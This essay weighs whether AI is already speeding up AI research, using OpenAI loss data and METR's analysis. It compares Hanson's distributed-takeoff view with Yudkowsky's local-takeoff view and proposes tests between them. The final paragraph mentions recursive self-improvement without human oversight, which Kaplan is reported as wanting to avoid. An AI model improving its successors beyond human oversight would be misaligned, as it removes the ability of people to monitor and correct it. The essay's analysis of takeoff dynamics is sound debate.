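If AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal, models should be improving faster. OpenAI has published one sign that they are, the loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, so it now falls as far in about seven weeks as it used to in a year.

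The timing makes AI research agents an unlikely main cause of the acceleration. At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher made only modest use of them, and work on the models released that spring must have begun earlier. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. According to gw, anyone who credits the jump to AI should first rule this out. That seems right, though gw's explanation fits the start of the acceleration better than it would fit another year at the same pace.

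Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Conversely, the loss data show a break in trend that does not appear in two broad indices of ability. METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

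The speed-ups that nostalgebraist found at OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar alternative explanation. Both could have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, with Anthropic adopting it later. People have credited Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 to coding agents, but OpenAI had a similar acceleration a year earlier, when agents were too weak to have caused it. If so, Anthropic caught up by using a method that had already worked for OpenAI.

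This evidence suggests that AI now does a large and quickly growing amount of useful work inside at least one leading company. Nobody has shown that this work has made the models improve much faster than they otherwise would have.

### Hanson's reading and Yudkowsky's

On Hanson's reading, the takeoff has started and is distributed. Models have improved through many advances in data, hardware and training, most of which reached other companies within months. The leaders depend on chip makers, power companies and investors, so their growth also drives growth in much of the economy. AI has contributed to AI research gradually, and several developers have their own research agents, so having them does not put any of them ahead of the others.

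Yudkowsky expected one project to escape its competitors once AI was doing the work of improving AI. People still direct that work, so on his reading the decisive stage has not begun. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the idea with an AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, although the rate of progress is the same. Companies that were close at 15 might not stay close at 200. The formula for partly automated research gives this some support, since most of the gain comes from automating the last few per cent of the work.

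In the exchange that the article describes, Christiano answered that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. OpenAI's figures fit that prediction very well. They also count against the idea that useful self-improvement would arrive all at once after somebody discovered the secret. But Christiano was arguing about how sudden the change would be, and a gradual rise in automation could still leave one company far ahead if it reached the final stage first and stopped sharing its models.

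Both readings need some revision. Hanson's distributed takeoff was supposed to have many competitors, but the present one has a few very rich leaders whose position depends on access to chips. Yudkowsky's reading has a more serious problem. He expected a small team with a deep insight. If the decisive stage is always still to come, no amount of close competition can count against his view. He tied fast growth to AI that improves AI from the beginning, so it would be unfair to say he invented the delay to save the theory. But anyone who defends his view now should say what would show that the stage has arrived.

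A reasonable time to start comparing developers is when a leading company can do several months of research with almost no human work. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If one developer reached that point and rivals with similar computing power fell further behind over the following year, that would be strong evidence against Hanson's view. The evidence would be stronger still if the rivals had hired some of the leader's staff and knew roughly how its system worked, because leaked knowledge would not have helped them keep up. If instead several companies automated their research and kept overtaking one another for a year or two, Yudkowsky's expectation of a local takeoff would be very hard to defend.

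Observers would have to measure the gap in ability as well as in time. The length of the tasks that the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so Mozilla's figure of a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. If that length doubled every month, the same lag would mean tasks 21 times as long. Rivals could therefore stay as many months behind as they are today while the leader's advantage became overwhelming.

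Agreements between companies could also invalidate the test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss data to encourage developers to adopt common limits that no developer would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), replied with a loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan says that loss has drawbacks as a limit, but supports shared measures and wants to avoid recursive self-improvement (an AI improving the system that makes its own further improvements) without human oversight. If the leader waits at such a limit, its competitors will catch up whether or not it could have left them behind.
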